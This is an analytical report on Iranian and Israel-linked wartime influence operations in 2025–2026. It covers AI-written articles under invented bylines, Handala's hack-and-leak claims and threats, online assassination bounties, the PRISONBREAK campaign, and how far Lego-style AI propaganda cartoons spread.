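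OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles. About a dozen outlets published or republished them, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The Jerusalem Post found "Noah Lamington" writing in International Policy Digest about a revolt against Netanyahu in Israel's parliament. "Ericka Feusier" had written about Iraq and American unemployment for several sites, including Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

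The articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the operation was about seven months old when the war began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) also notes that the number of articles rose afterwards. In both this operation and Clemson's network, people who were already active before the war did more once it began.

This kind of deception is hard for fact-checkers to catch because an opinion article about Netanyahu's troubles may contain no false statements. Its false byline hides from readers that someone in Iran wanted them to see the argument.

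OpenAI rated the operation's impact four on its six-point scale because it had placed material in established media. Such placements show access to editors but are a poor measure of how much the operation influenced readers. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized. One had nearly two million Facebook followers, but only some of them would have seen an article by an invented journalist.

The operators also used ChatGPT to produce large numbers of social media comments that portrayed America as the aggressor, Israel as an unreliable ally, and Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The comments appear to have drawn little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found that stories placed in established outlets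 seemed to reach more people than posts from fake accounts across the Russian and Iranian campaigns it examined.

Influence campaigns were inventing journalists before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI compared these seven to "Alice Donovan", a freelance writer whom a Russian campaign had made up by 2017. AI provided fluent English at low cost, for both the articles and the pitches. Two years earlier, Iran's fake American news sites had sometimes published their chatbot instructions by mistake, but an editor who received an article from "Noah Lamington" had no such warning.

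OpenAI could see that a group of accounts from Iran was using ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and was working in both Persian and English. Investigators found that people in Iran or elsewhere in West Asia were running social media accounts for several of the invented journalists. Editors don't normally check X's location labels, but one who did might have become suspicious.

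The operators also used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their own achievements. OpenAI said that both the Iranian and Russian operators used "questionable or outright deceitful" methods to exaggerate their effectiveness. Their superiors may therefore believe that the campaigns work better than they do. Internal Iranian documents that claim success may be unreliable, since the writers may have been trying to impress their superiors.

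### Basij volunteers and lessons in AI

The 289 Basij-linked accounts that Lesser and Riofrio documented in January were identifiable because they posted the same text almost simultaneously. A chatbot could have reworded every post in seconds, so the people running the accounts either weren't using AI for this or didn't think it was worth the effort.

They may become more careful. At FDD's panel in May, Lesser said he and his colleagues had found a YouTube channel associated with the Basij that taught people how to make content with AI. The channel predated the Lego videos. He also said the Basij recruits participants through Telegram and Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, as the organisers of the fake Israeli accounts had done through Telegram in June 2025.

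Lesser argued that crowdsourcing and AI work well together. A militia can easily find thousands of willing supporters, but few of them are designers or marketers or write good English. AI lets them produce something passable, without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to expose them. The argument is convincing, but the channel shows only that someone was offering the training. Lesser did not say how many people watched it or give examples of what they made afterward.

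Some of this activity is also done openly. Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies when people work together behind false identities. A Basij member who defends the government under his own name isn't breaking it, even if he uses AI and someone on Telegram suggested the subject. A count of Basij-linked accounts can therefore include volunteers who are open about who they are.

### How networks return

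The operators of the pre-war network that Meta removed tried to return to Instagram soon afterward. They created new accounts quickly, without the elaborate characters they had used before. The operators had previously impersonated American academics, but some of the new accounts tried to influence Iranians by joining conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. Others were American personas that posted almost nothing, and Meta thought the operators were probably saving them for later.

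The returning accounts did little except comment on other people's posts. Meta's automated systems removed some of them, and its investigators found and removed others. The first removal didn't stop the operators, but it made their work worse, because a fake persona such as a political scientist with a doctorate, matching photographs and months of posts takes effort to replace.

OpenAI had a similar experience with STORM-2035, Microsoft's name for an Iranian operation behind some of the fake American news sites of 2024. OpenAI first disrupted the operation that August. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the company had banned five more ChatGPT accounts, whose output appeared on sites and accounts tied to STORM-2035 or to a second Iranian operation, the International Union of Virtual Media. OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the operation had returned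 again by June 2025. This time the operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian to write batches of short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as local residents posted on X.

Those comments concerned American, British, Irish and Venezuelan politics. The languages and most of the countries match the network that Murray and Linvill described nine months later, so OpenAI, which saw prompts, and Clemson, which saw posts, may have described the same operators. Matching targets can't prove this, because two Iranian agencies could easily choose the same countries. If the operators were the same, adding up the disclosures would count one operation twice.

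Police removals are even harder to compare. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, announced in May that it had shut down thousands of accounts linked to the Revolutionary Guards across 19 countries between February and April. The Guards' designation as a terrorist organisation on 19 February had given police a legal basis to act. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, the targets included the Guards' main X account, which had more than 150,000 followers. That account published propaganda openly. Europol acted because of who was behind the accounts, whereas Meta acts against deception, so Europol's total is not a count of fake personas like the Scottish ones.

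### What the disclosures miss

Meta and OpenAI can report only the networks they find, so a larger number of disclosures may mean better detection, more Iranian activity or both. The August report describes three Iranian networks and the March report describes two, but the difference doesn't measure how much the war increased Iran's efforts. The reports cover periods of different lengths, and Meta doesn't say when the people behind the three later networks began operating.

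Each investigator also sees only part of the activity. Meta can inspect connections and devices on its own services, but not on X, where the pre-war network it disclosed began, or on Telegram, where organisers recruit. OpenAI can see what people ask ChatGPT to write, but not what they write with another company's model. Clemson's researchers can follow accounts across platforms, but mostly have to rely on public information.

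Meta found low engagement on Instagram, but Iran's covert accounts may have succeeded elsewhere. The 25 million TikTok views that Alethea reported don't prove that they did, because the link to Iran is only suspected.

Harding (2026), in *Is Iran's 'bot army' to blame for violent protests across Europe?*, reported on 2 December that a network of bot farms and pro-Tehran influencers was suspected of intensifying street protests in Albania and France. Iran has a history of hostile operations against Albania, so the suspicion is reasonable. But French public sector workers were already striking over pay and the cost of living in November, so they had their own reasons to protest. To support the claim, investigators would have to link the accounts to Iran and show that their posts reached people who took part in the violence.

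## Hacking, leaks and threats used for psychological effect

Handala, a hacking group that the US government ties to Iran's intelligence ministry, MOIS, announces its break-ins on its own websites, often with threats. Victims or officials have confirmed parts of its claims, but seldom the most alarming parts.

To turn a break-in into an influence operation, hackers have to publicize it, whereas spies usually keep it secret. The hackers get into an account, typically by tricking its owner, and select material that will embarrass or frighten people. They publish it under the name of an invented activist so that their government can deny involvement. State media and friendly accounts then spread the news, which makes the victim feel exposed and may make other people worry that they are next. In 2024, Iranian hackers stole and selected material but struggled to get anyone to publish it.

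### The Trump campaign hack of 2024

The Justice Department's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* describes charges against three employees of the Revolutionary Guards. It alleges that they had been trying since 2020 to get into the accounts of American officials, journalists and others by sending emails in the names of prominent people and building fake login pages. It also alleges that around May 2024 they got into personal accounts belonging to people connected with Trump's campaign and took internal documents.

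The hackers offered the material to Trump's opponents first. Between 27 June and 3 July they emailed three people they believed to be associated with Joe Biden's campaign, but nobody replied. On 22 July, the day after Biden left the race, they turned to journalists. Someone calling himself "Robert" began writing to Politico from an AOL address, CNN (2024) reported, and the New York Times and the Washington Post received similar files. The files included a 271-page dossier that Trump's campaign had compiled to vet JD Vance as a running mate.

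Two people confirmed to Politico and the Post that the dossier was genuine, according to ABC News' *News outlets were leaked insider material from the Trump campaign*. When Politico asked where it came from, Robert answered, "I suggest you don't be curious about where I got them from."

None of the three outlets published the documents. Politico's spokesman said its editors found the questions about where the files came from more newsworthy than the files. The Post said it weighed authenticity, the source's motives and the public interest, and the Times wouldn't discuss its reasons. Withholding the material, which Trump called "boring", was easier because the dossier drew on public information and reporters soon found Vance's old criticisms of Trump for themselves.

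Editors also remembered 2016, when WikiLeaks published emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman. Anyone could read those emails, so newspapers couldn't have kept them secret by holding back. Robert wrote to newsrooms privately, so they could decide whether to make the material public. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at ProPublica, thought they "overlearned the lesson of 2016", because the dossier might have revealed which of Vance's remarks worried the campaign most. His objection is fair, but readers would have gained only modestly from publication, and in July the editors still didn't know who Robert was.

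The campaign announced on 10 August that it had been hacked and blamed Iran, without giving evidence. Iran denied it. Nine days later ODNI (2024), the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, attributed the hack to Iran in a joint statement with the FBI and the cyberdefence agency CISA, but gave little evidence. The September indictment gave names and dates and described the methods.

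Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist, eventually published the Vance dossier in late September, and X suspended his account under its policy on hacked material, according to Axios' *X suspends journalist who shared leaked Vance docs* (2024). By then the public already knew that the government blamed Iran for stealing it.

Robert reappeared in 2025 and told Reuters that he might release 100 gigabytes of data from people close to Trump, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Dawn reported that CISA dismissed this as "digital propaganda". Reuters could not verify the new claim. The threat made headlines, but by late March 2026 Robert had released none of the data and had not answered Reuters' messages for months.

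Neither the Justice Department's announcement nor ODNI's statement mentions AI. But CNN noted that AI and other tools for manipulating documents have made it harder for editors to confirm that a leak is genuine.

### Who is behind Handala

Handala appeared in 2023, during the war in Gaza, and is named after a refugee boy in a Palestinian cartoon. It presents itself as a group of pro-Palestinian volunteers. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department seized four websites and said that Iran's intelligence ministry (MOIS) had used them all for "attempted psychological operations". Two belonged to Handala and two to a front posing as an activist group, which had claimed thefts from the Albanian government in 2022. The FBI had connected the four sites through shared leak sites, shared methods and Iranian internet addresses.

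Private researchers link Handala to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS). DomainTools, in *MOIS Linked MOIST GRASSHOPPER / Homeland Justice / KarmaBelow80 / Handala Hackers* (2026), has high confidence that Handala and its sister groups are brands of one coordinated system aligned with MOIS. Recorded Future (2026) places them under the ministry's counterterrorism division and a deputy minister whom Israeli air strikes killed in early March. The leaks continued after his death. Rempfer (2026) is more cautious, allowing in *Iran-linked hackers sent menacing texts to US service members* that there may be no direct chain of command. The evidence for a link to the ministry is strong, but it doesn't establish who approves each leak.

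In December 2025, Naftali Bennett, a former Israeli prime minister, denied that hackers had breached his phone. Hours later he admitted that his contact list was circulating, along with "real and fake photos and chats", according to Helm (2025), in *Former Israeli PM Naftali Bennett says Telegram account hacked*. Bennett was preparing to run against Netanyahu and had an obvious interest in casting doubt on the pictures. But if a leak does mix real and false material, it is hard to answer, because a victim who calls one photograph fake invites questions about all the others. Bennett didn't explain how the fakes were made, so there is no basis for assuming that AI was involved.

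### Kash Patel's old emails

Handala's claims about Americans became more believable after 11 March, when it said it had wiped a vast amount of data belonging to Stryker, a medical device company in Michigan. CyberScoop's *Iranian hackers, Handala, claim to compromise FBI Director Kash Patel’s personal data* reports that threat researchers found the claim about Stryker credible. The Justice Department also describes a destructive attack that day on an American medical technology firm, which it doesn't name.

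When the department seized the websites, FBI Director Kash Patel said, "We took down four of their operation's pillars and we're not done." Eight days later, Handala announced that it had hacked him. It offered the public his emails and "even classified files", and boasted that it had brought the FBI's systems "to its knees".

The material it published was less impressive, consisting of personal photographs and a sample of more than 300 emails dated between 2010 and 2019, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that many of the records seemed to concern Patel's travel and business more than ten years earlier. The FBI confirmed that hackers had targeted his personal email, and said the information was "historical in nature and involves no government information". Reuters couldn't authenticate the messages, but the email address matched one that earlier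 data breaches had linked to Patel.

Handala seems to have broken into an old private mailbox and advertised this as a hack of the FBI. The dates support the bureau's account, although the FBI had its own reason to play the matter down and Reuters found some work correspondence in the sample.

Handala called the leak retaliation for the seizures. SecurityWeek notes, however, that nobody has established when the break-in happened, and that it may date from Iran's targeting of Trump's circle in 2024. If so, somebody kept the emails until they could be released as retaliation. But the men charged over the 2024 campaign hack worked for the Revolutionary Guards, so either one Iranian agency gave the material to another or the ministry had also targeted the same people.

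Gil Messing of the Israeli security company Check Point told Reuters that the Iranians wanted to embarrass American officials and "make them feel vulnerable". Leaking old photos of the head of the FBI can do that as well as leaking state secrets.

### The messages to Marines

On 27 April some American service members in the Gulf received WhatsApp messages. At least one began, "Your identities are fully known to our missile units," and warned of drones and missiles to come. The next day Handala said it had published the names and personal details of 2,379 Marines. CGTN's *Iranian hack team claims to expose personal data of thousands* (2026) reports that the group called this "just a drop in the ocean" and claimed to also hold information on troops' movements.

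The Naval Criminal Investigative Service confirmed to Rempfer that Marines and sailors had received a threatening message, but wouldn't say how many. It said it was investigating with the FBI. Raw Story's *Thousands of US service members targeted in suspected Iranian cyberattack* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of early signs that at least some of the leaked information was authentic. Rempfer found that some of the phone numbers looked incomplete or out of date.

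The messages and some of the data were therefore real. Officials did not confirm the total of 2,379, the claim about troop movements or any breach of a military computer. Names and phone numbers can come from old leaks or commercial data sellers, and a missile crew would need more than a Marine's phone number to know where he sleeps.

Ensar Seker of the security firm SOCRadar argued that the accuracy of the whole list matters less than whether Handala had enough real information to reach and frighten individuals. Handala did reach people in Bahrain. Iran had struck the American base there on the first day of the war, so they had good reason to take a missile threat seriously. The number who were frightened is unknown.

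### Robert Malley and other claims

In early May, Handala claimed to have taken 150,000 emails from Robert Malley, the US special envoy for Iran from 2021 to 2023. It called him the "chief architect" of sanctions, although he is best known for trying to revive the 2015 nuclear agreement. Graphika (2026), a company that tracks online influence, calls the hack "alleged" and records no confirmation from Malley or the government.

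The claim isn't absurd, since Republican lawmakers alleged in 2024 that a "hostile cyber actor" had already got into Malley's email or phone (Linn, 2024, *Was top US Iran negotiator suspended due to 'hostile cyber actor'*). But an allegation by his political opponents can't confirm a claim hackers made two years later, and Handala could have read about the allegation in the newspapers.

Two other wartime claims are similarly uncertain. In March Handala published what it said were the details of Lockheed Martin employees in the Middle East and told them to leave Israel. The company said only that it was aware of the reports. In April the group claimed that it had had access "for years" to the devices of Herzi Halevi, Israel's former army chief, and had taken 19,000 images and videos. It released a few dozen, which suggest that it had some kind of access but do not show how long the access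 lasted or how extensive it was.

### How hackers and propagandists help each other

Few people would look for a hackers' website if others did not promote its material. Handala stamped its website's name on the Halevi pictures, so everyone who reposted one also advertised the group. The Iranian state channels PressTV and HispanTV promoted the Patel leak. Iranian state media also promoted the Malley claim, with help from pro-Russian accounts. China's CGTN repeated the claim about the Marines on the day Handala made it.

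The same publicity helps the group survive. Graphika found that after the seizures in March, Handala quickly announced two backup sites, and state media and supporters spread the news on six platforms. When Telegram closes one of Handala's channels, other hacking groups direct people to the new one. Seker told Rempfer that building and publicising a replacement used to take weeks.

In return, the hackers give propagandists something to report. A claim about Patel's mailbox is harder to dismiss than a picture of a sunken aircraft carrier, because the FBI has to admit that part of it is true. The attack on Stryker also made later claims more believable, even those without proof. Other groups claim hacks they did not carry out. Several took credit for a Microsoft outage on 16 March. A Russian group produced a supposedly stolen Pentagon document dated 2026 but signed by Mark Esper, who left office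 as defence secretary in 2020.

Handala also sends threats privately. According to the Justice Department, Handala emailed two people around 1 March, one of them in the United States, as part of a campaign against Iranian dissidents and journalists. It claimed to have given their home addresses to a Mexican drug cartel and offered $250,000 for their murder. The department doesn't say that the cartel accepted the offer or knew of it. The recipients had no way to check, and Iran's past plots against exiles gave them reason to take the threat seriously.

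There is no good evidence that Handala used AI in its break-ins or threats. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention it, and neither do Graphika's entries on the group. The email to the two critics contained grammatical mistakes that a chatbot would have corrected. Lesser's account covers both the hacking and the AI cartoons, and they serve the same campaign, but the hacking would look much the same without chatbots.

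### The price on Trump's head

In July 2025, shortly after the twelve-day war, a website named after the Arabic word for revenge appeared to be raising money for Trump's assassination. It went up within days of a senior Iranian cleric's religious ruling calling for Trump's death. For a few days it showed Trump with a sniper's sight over his temple. By 9 July a counter on the page had passed $40 million.

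Lesser and Maria Riofrio traced the site for FDD. It ran on WordPress, a common publishing program, and had a page for one author's username. They found a nearly identical username on the messaging app Eitaa, on an account that used the site's logo. The same man's profile on an audio chat service gave an email address. WordPress sometimes exposes a code computed from an author's email address, and the code the researchers computed from this address matched the one on the site.

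The match is much stronger evidence than the similar usernames, because two different addresses almost never produce the same code. It links the man to the site, but to link the site to the state, FDD relied on a 2021 teaching profile that described him as a specialist at state radio, part of the broadcaster IRIB. The profile suggests that he once worked there, but FDD published no evidence that IRIB ordered the site.

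FDD couldn't verify the $40 million, which the counter presented as pledges. The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Post, nevertheless wrote that the effort "has raised $40 million". Lesser recalled at FDD's panel that some people had offered the deed to a farm or used cars.

Lesser argued that it makes no difference whether the money exists, because the offer might still move somebody to violence, though he conceded that a person already considering murder probably doesn't need to be paid. His argument is stronger when applied to the people who protect a president, who can't ignore a reward merely because the sponsor may be unable to pay it. Real plots also make the threat more credible. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced the conviction of Asif Merchant over a murder-for-hire scheme whose targets included Trump. DarkOwl's *The Kill Trump Bounties* (2026) describes Merchant as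 an Iranian intelligence agent.

Nothing suggests that the site's creator used AI. Lesser called the site "poorly made", and its video game, in which players shot at Netanyahu, was written in Scratch, a programming language for children. The ChatGPT translations that FDD documented that summer came from the separate network of fake Israelis.

Larger rewards for killing Trump were offered during the war. In March 2026 a mass text message invited Iranians to support a new one, and a Tehran news site reported 290,000 supporters and $25 million. Iran International's *Mass text in Iran promotes Trump assassination campaign, $25m pledged* (2026) reports that, according to the campaign's website, this money had been pledged but not collected. DarkOwl, a security firm, later cited Iran International for the claim that the $25 million "had been donated". The link in the message didn't open outside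 Iran, so its first audience was Iranians at home.

On 24 March, Handala offered $50 million for the killing of Trump and Netanyahu, in response to a US government offer of up to $10 million for information about the group's members. DarkOwl found the offer still on Handala's website in late July but gives no evidence that the group has the money.

Such offers depend on other people to repeat them. Ben Am (2025), writing for FDD about another website that threatened Israelis, concluded that the news coverage had already achieved Iran's goal of scaring them, though he didn't measure anyone's fear. Still, when a newspaper reports the figure on a crude web page's counter as $40 million raised, it makes the threat look more serious than the page's author could.

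## How the 2026 effort differs from the twelve-day war of 2025

Lesser's argument that Iran did something new in 2026 depends on a comparison with the twelve-day war of June 2025. In his RFE/RL interview, he said that Iran's wartime fakes in 2025 were largely for people in Iran, and that its AI propaganda for foreigners had not worked particularly well until 2026, when Iran found forms that Americans enjoy. The evidence for the second claim is much better.

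### Fake victories in June 2025

Israel began the war on 13 June 2025 by bombing nuclear and military sites and killing senior commanders. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

During the fighting, Iranian state media shared an AI-generated picture of a downed F-35, an American-made stealth fighter that Israel flies. Lesser told PolitiFact that Iran uses such content to "increase public confidence in its defense capabilities". That reading is sensible because Israel was bombing Tehran, and the government had an obvious reason to reassure people there. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a Washington group that tracks foreign propaganda, found at least two misleading images on Iranian state media, one made with AI and one unrelated to the war. It also found that Israel's military had posted old footage as if it showed the latest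 attacks.

On 21 June FDD described another fake, a video in which a missile slowly crosses the Tel Aviv skyline and hits a 13-storey block of flats, which collapses at once. No such attack took place. This video is harder to assign to one audience, because it could both encourage Iranians and frighten Israelis. The Israeli watchdog FakeReporter found Hebrew-language networks spreading fake strike videos, false claims about F-35s and a doctored video of Netanyahu, according to Ynet's *Without firing a single shot*. The F-35 story therefore reached Israelis as well as Iranians.

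Ari Ben Am, who has also written for FDD, gave the home audience less weight than Lesser did. He told the New York Times that Iran seemed to be addressing Iranians and the wider region as much as Israel (Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon, 2025, *In Mideast, The Warfare Goes Online*).

Some of the fakes may not have come from either government. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, described a video, most likely made with Google's Veo video generator, of Israelis marching for peace with signs in Hebrew-looking gibberish. A similar clip showed Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!" EDMO pointed out that anyone with a smartphone could now make such videos in minutes.

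### Posing as Israelis and Americans

Lesser helped to uncover the best evidence that Iranians were also trying to influence foreigners that June. On 20 June, during the war, FDD exposed the Telegram channel Car Online, whose volunteers posed as Israelis. Its organisers taught them to set up accounts and translate their posts with ChatGPT. At the FDD panel, Lesser recalled demoralising messages such as "I'm losing all hope" and said his team had kept copies of the training videos. He also said the volunteers translated into English, which seems to be a slip, since FDD wrote at the time that they translated into Hebrew.

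ChatGPT let people who didn't know Hebrew take part, but it couldn't attract readers to new accounts. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, judged that Iran's AI campaigns during the war had limited reach and engagement.

Other operations addressed Israelis too. Iran Hayom, the imitation newspaper, had opened most of its channels in April 2025 and posted in Hebrew and English. FDD found that when the war began, it threatened Israelis and posted almost entirely about the fighting, and that after the ceasefire it portrayed Iran as the winner. From 14 June, a supposed leak of the names and careers of about 40 Israeli pilots spread on social media. FDD called it a fabrication. Handala's 2026 list of Marines was a similar threat, but some of its data seems to have been real.

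Iran also appears to have tried to reach Americans in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that a study by Israel's Diaspora Affairs Ministry found hundreds of coordinated fake accounts on X. Many posted in English that a "Jewish lobby" was dragging Washington into the war. Dozens posed as progressive activists, Black Lives Matter supporters or "America-first" Republicans. The ministry's investigators thought the Revolutionary Guards probably directed the people responsible.

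If they were right, the political appeal of the 2026 cartoons was not new. Lesser was struck by a Lego video that referred to Black Lives Matter protests, but fake supporters of that movement had apparently been posting for Iran nine months earlier.

The ministry is not a neutral source, because Israel's government benefits if American opposition to a war with Iran looks like Iran's work. The ministry also said the fake accounts produced up to 60% of the traffic on key wartime hashtags. That figure measures how much the accounts posted, and few real people may have read those hashtags.

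Israel Hayom (2025) reported on similar Israeli research, possibly from the same study, covering about 100 X accounts that looked automated and had published 241,712 posts in June. The newspaper said the accounts posted thousands of messages a day. The total averages about 80 posts a day per account, so "thousands" can describe only a few of the accounts, or all of them together.

Audience estimates have a similar problem. CSIS cites 224 million estimated views for Iranian accounts in 2025 but only 126,000 engagements, such as likes and reposts, or about one for every 1,800 views. Either very few viewers cared, or the estimate includes many people who could have seen a post but didn't.

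Britain was another target. Cyabra, a social media analysis firm, described fake British profiles that went silent for 16 days and then returned with openly pro-Iranian material. One posted a cartoon of Israelis as rats running for shelter from an Iranian eagle. The Forward reported that Cyabra's Brahmy told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that the silence and the drop in activity that followed were "definitive indicators of centralized command and control". That claim is too strong, because an internet shutdown in Iran could silence thousands of people with no common boss, so the gap is better evidence of where the operators were than of who directed them.

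Iran kept using these methods after it found a better one. In June 2026 an Israeli ministry reported that Iranian accounts were still impersonating Israeli soldiers, university staff and civilians, according to Israel National News. A commentator quoted by Penley of Fox News said Iran had followed "this exact same playbook since June of 2025". That is true of the fabricated battle pictures, since a downed F-35 in 2025 and a burning aircraft carrier in 2026 served the same purpose. Recorded Future (2026) concluded in July that AI had improved Iran's tactics without changing the strategic logic behind them. Lesser's contrast between the two wars is much stronger for the cartoons than for the rest of what Iran did.

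### PRISONBREAK

An AI-assisted campaign also targeted Iranians in June 2025. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, named it PRISONBREAK because it tried to start a jailbreak in Tehran. This was the Israel-linked network of fake X profiles that Fittarelli and colleagues exposed. Its operators created the profiles in 2023 but barely used them until January 2025.

On 23 June Israel bombed Evin Prison, where Iran holds many political prisoners, between 11:17 and 12:18. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-made video of a blast at the prison entrance. The first apparently genuine video of the damage that Fittarelli and colleagues found on X appeared at 12:06. Several international news outlets presented the fake video as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated.

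From 12:36 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go and free the prisoners. The appeal failed, and it was reckless because the bombing had ended only minutes earlier and had killed 80 people, by the Iranian authorities' count.

How quickly the video appeared suggests its makers knew about the strike in advance. Myers and colleagues reported that posts foreshadowing the attack appeared hours before it, which would strengthen the case. But the earliest post about the strike that Citizen Lab found in the network came 35 minutes after the first bombs, so either the earlier posts came from other accounts or one of the timings is wrong.

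Fittarelli and colleagues could not prove that Israel was responsible, and they considered American involvement the next most likely explanation. Several clues count against an American operator, including working hours that fit a Middle Eastern time zone and the network's promotion of a pro-Israeli account.

PRISONBREAK, like Iran's fake Israelis, struggled to find an audience. A few posts did better, including a second Evin video with 46,000 views, but the operators had help from large X discussion groups and possibly from paid promotion. In August they shared an AI-made music video in which three well-known Iranian singers, all former prisoners, seem to call for revolution. It had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab checked. In Citizen Lab's *Prison Break* (2025), Fittarelli said the campaign "never had any traction in real life".

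The video of the prison gate was the exception because journalists shared it. Both sides could now produce fluent text and passable video in the enemy's language, but accounts posing as Israelis or Iranians still started with no followers or friends.

### The American news sites of 2024

Iran had tried AI on foreign audiences well before the twelve-day war. PolitiFact reported that in December 2023 an Iranian hacking group took over streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Britain and broadcast a bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader reported on Palestinian casualties.

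In 2024, STORM-2035 ran four fake American news sites, some of which used AI to repackage articles from real news organisations. Lesser told the FDD panel that Iran had designed sites for particular groups, including veterans, the far right, the left, African Americans and Muslims in Michigan.

The execution was much worse than the planning. Savannah Times, which posed as a Georgia newspaper, ran an out-of-place obituary for a president, presumably Iran's Ebrahim Raisi, who had died that May. Other articles still contained the chatbot instructions, and none of the sites went viral.

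Lesser attributes part of the later improvement to better models, but a better model wouldn't have prevented the mistake in these articles. Whoever copied the text onto the site either didn't read it or couldn't read English well enough to notice.

The failure also narrows down what was new in 2026. Two years earlier, Iran already had AI, English text, an American audience and detailed ideas about which Americans to address, but it was asking them to visit an unfamiliar website and read the news there. The 2026 cartoons appeared in feeds people were already scrolling through, and viewers could enjoy them without trusting whoever made them.

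### Explosive Media before and after

Explosive Media is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same outlet tried two approaches. Its Persian videos with human presenters drew few viewers in 2025, but its English Lego cartoons drew a large audience in March 2026. At least one presenter from the early videos seems to have stayed with the outlet.

The outlet opened the day after the 2025 ceasefire, so its early videos show what these people made just after the war, not during it.

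Several other things changed between the two periods. The outlet started on Telegram and Instagram, the two most popular platforms in Iran, and added TikTok after its first success in English. The Lego videos drew more views on TikTok than on any other platform RRM Canada compared. People also had a new war to watch videos about, and Russian and Iranian state accounts promoted the first English cartoon.

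The outlet's Persian cartoons could help separate the effect of the Lego style from that of the language, but RRM Canada gives no view counts for them, and most Iranians were offline anyway. The timing might also help, because Combs reported that the Lego style first appeared in February, which would put it before the change of language. But nobody has published figures for those weeks.

### Why the cartoons did better

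Lesser's argument that better AI models made the difference relies on comparing China's crude Lego film of 2020 with Iran's cartoons of 2026. That comparison spans six years, so it provides little evidence about what changed in the nine months after June 2025. Video generators were already good enough that June to fool news editors with fake footage of the prison, though they still made mistakes. In the fake protest song of August 2025, a singer's neck tattoo vanishes and reappears, and a man walks backwards. Such errors are harder to notice in toy figures, because viewers don't know how a toy should move. Newer models probably made it easier to make cartoons quickly, but Iran's covert operators could use the same models, and most of their accounts still drew few followers in 2026.

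The timing casts doubt on the explanation, which Lesser repeated, that younger makers account for the improvement. To Vima's article described the early Explosive Media videos as commentary by a young Iranian, so the outlet already had a young maker in 2025. It may have lacked money or official encouragement. The makers have not said when the Iranian government became a customer, but if it was between the two wars, that could explain the improvement better than the makers' age.

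Humour is a more promising explanation. RRM Canada cites the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which thinks jokes drew in "politically uninvested people" who would otherwise have ignored material about the war. But PRISONBREAK also used mockery in 2025, when it shared an AI video of Khamenei stealing water from a baby, and the video didn't make the network popular.

The solemn Lego film by the state-run institute Revayat-e Fath is another reason to doubt that humour alone explains the videos' popularity. If GB News posted that film on TikTok, as the caption suggests, Lego figures could draw many views without jokes. That would favour 404 Media's explanation that people everywhere recognise Lego.

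The BBC, CNN and the New York Times all reported on the cartoons, and RRM Canada thinks this coverage also helped them spread further. But editors cover viral videos because they are already popular, so the coverage does more to explain how the cartoons became famous than how they first became popular.

The war itself and the change of format probably mattered most. In 2025 the United States fought only in the last three days, so most Americans had little time to become angry about the war. In 2026 the United States fought from the first morning, fuel prices rose, and the heaviest fighting lasted almost six weeks. Propagandists had a large audience of Americans who were already angry about the war, and the Bluesky posts that CSIS studied spread best when they played on this kind of domestic division.

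They also had time to experiment. Explosive Media released its first English cartoon on the eighth day of the 2026 war. In the 2025 war, the eighth day was 20 June, two days before the United States joined and four days before the ceasefire.

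## How many people saw the material and whether it changed minds

Explosive Media's English cartoons drew far more viewers than its Persian videos had in 2025, but it is hard to say how many more. Journalists and officials quote figures ranging from 83 million to more than a billion for Iran's wartime propaganda, and each figure measures something different. None of them shows how many Americans watched or whether it changed their minds.

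### What the big numbers count

Only RRM Canada counted the Lego cartoons separately. Its analysts estimated an audience of at least 83 million for March 2026, then gave a looser estimate of 200 million for the same month. The figure of one billion views comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026). Brandt gave the figure of roughly 900 million for official Iranian accounts on X. The 145 million figure first appeared in Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026).

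| Source | What was counted | Where | When (2026) | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM Canada | Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | Apparently Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube | March | 83 million |
| RRM Canada | The same videos, including views it thought it had missed | Not stated | March | 200 million |
| ISD | Every post by 41 accounts in two networks | X | 28 February to 27 March | 1.1 billion |
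| Brandt | Posts by official Iranian accounts | X | First fifty days of the war | 900 million |
| Cyabra | Posts promoting Iran's story of the war | X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | 28 February to 7 March | 145 million |

The view count ISD published covers everything the 41 accounts posted, whether or not it was made with AI, but RRM Canada cites ISD for over a billion views of Iran's "broader AI-driven operations", including videos in the style of Minecraft and Pixar. The larger network's most popular post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Its roughly 200 posts mentioning Epstein, a frequent subject of the cartoons, got 17.7 million views, about 2% of that network's total. ISD found that Iranian and Russian officials had shared some of the posts, but it had no other evidence that a state was behind either network. It could not tell whether the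 operators were motivated by money or by a cause.

An earlier version of the figure was even less precise. ISD's *Iran war highlights dangers of AI-generated media* (2026), a notice about AP's coverage of the research, refers to roughly two dozen accounts circulating AI-generated content. A reader could easily assume that all of the billion views were of that content.

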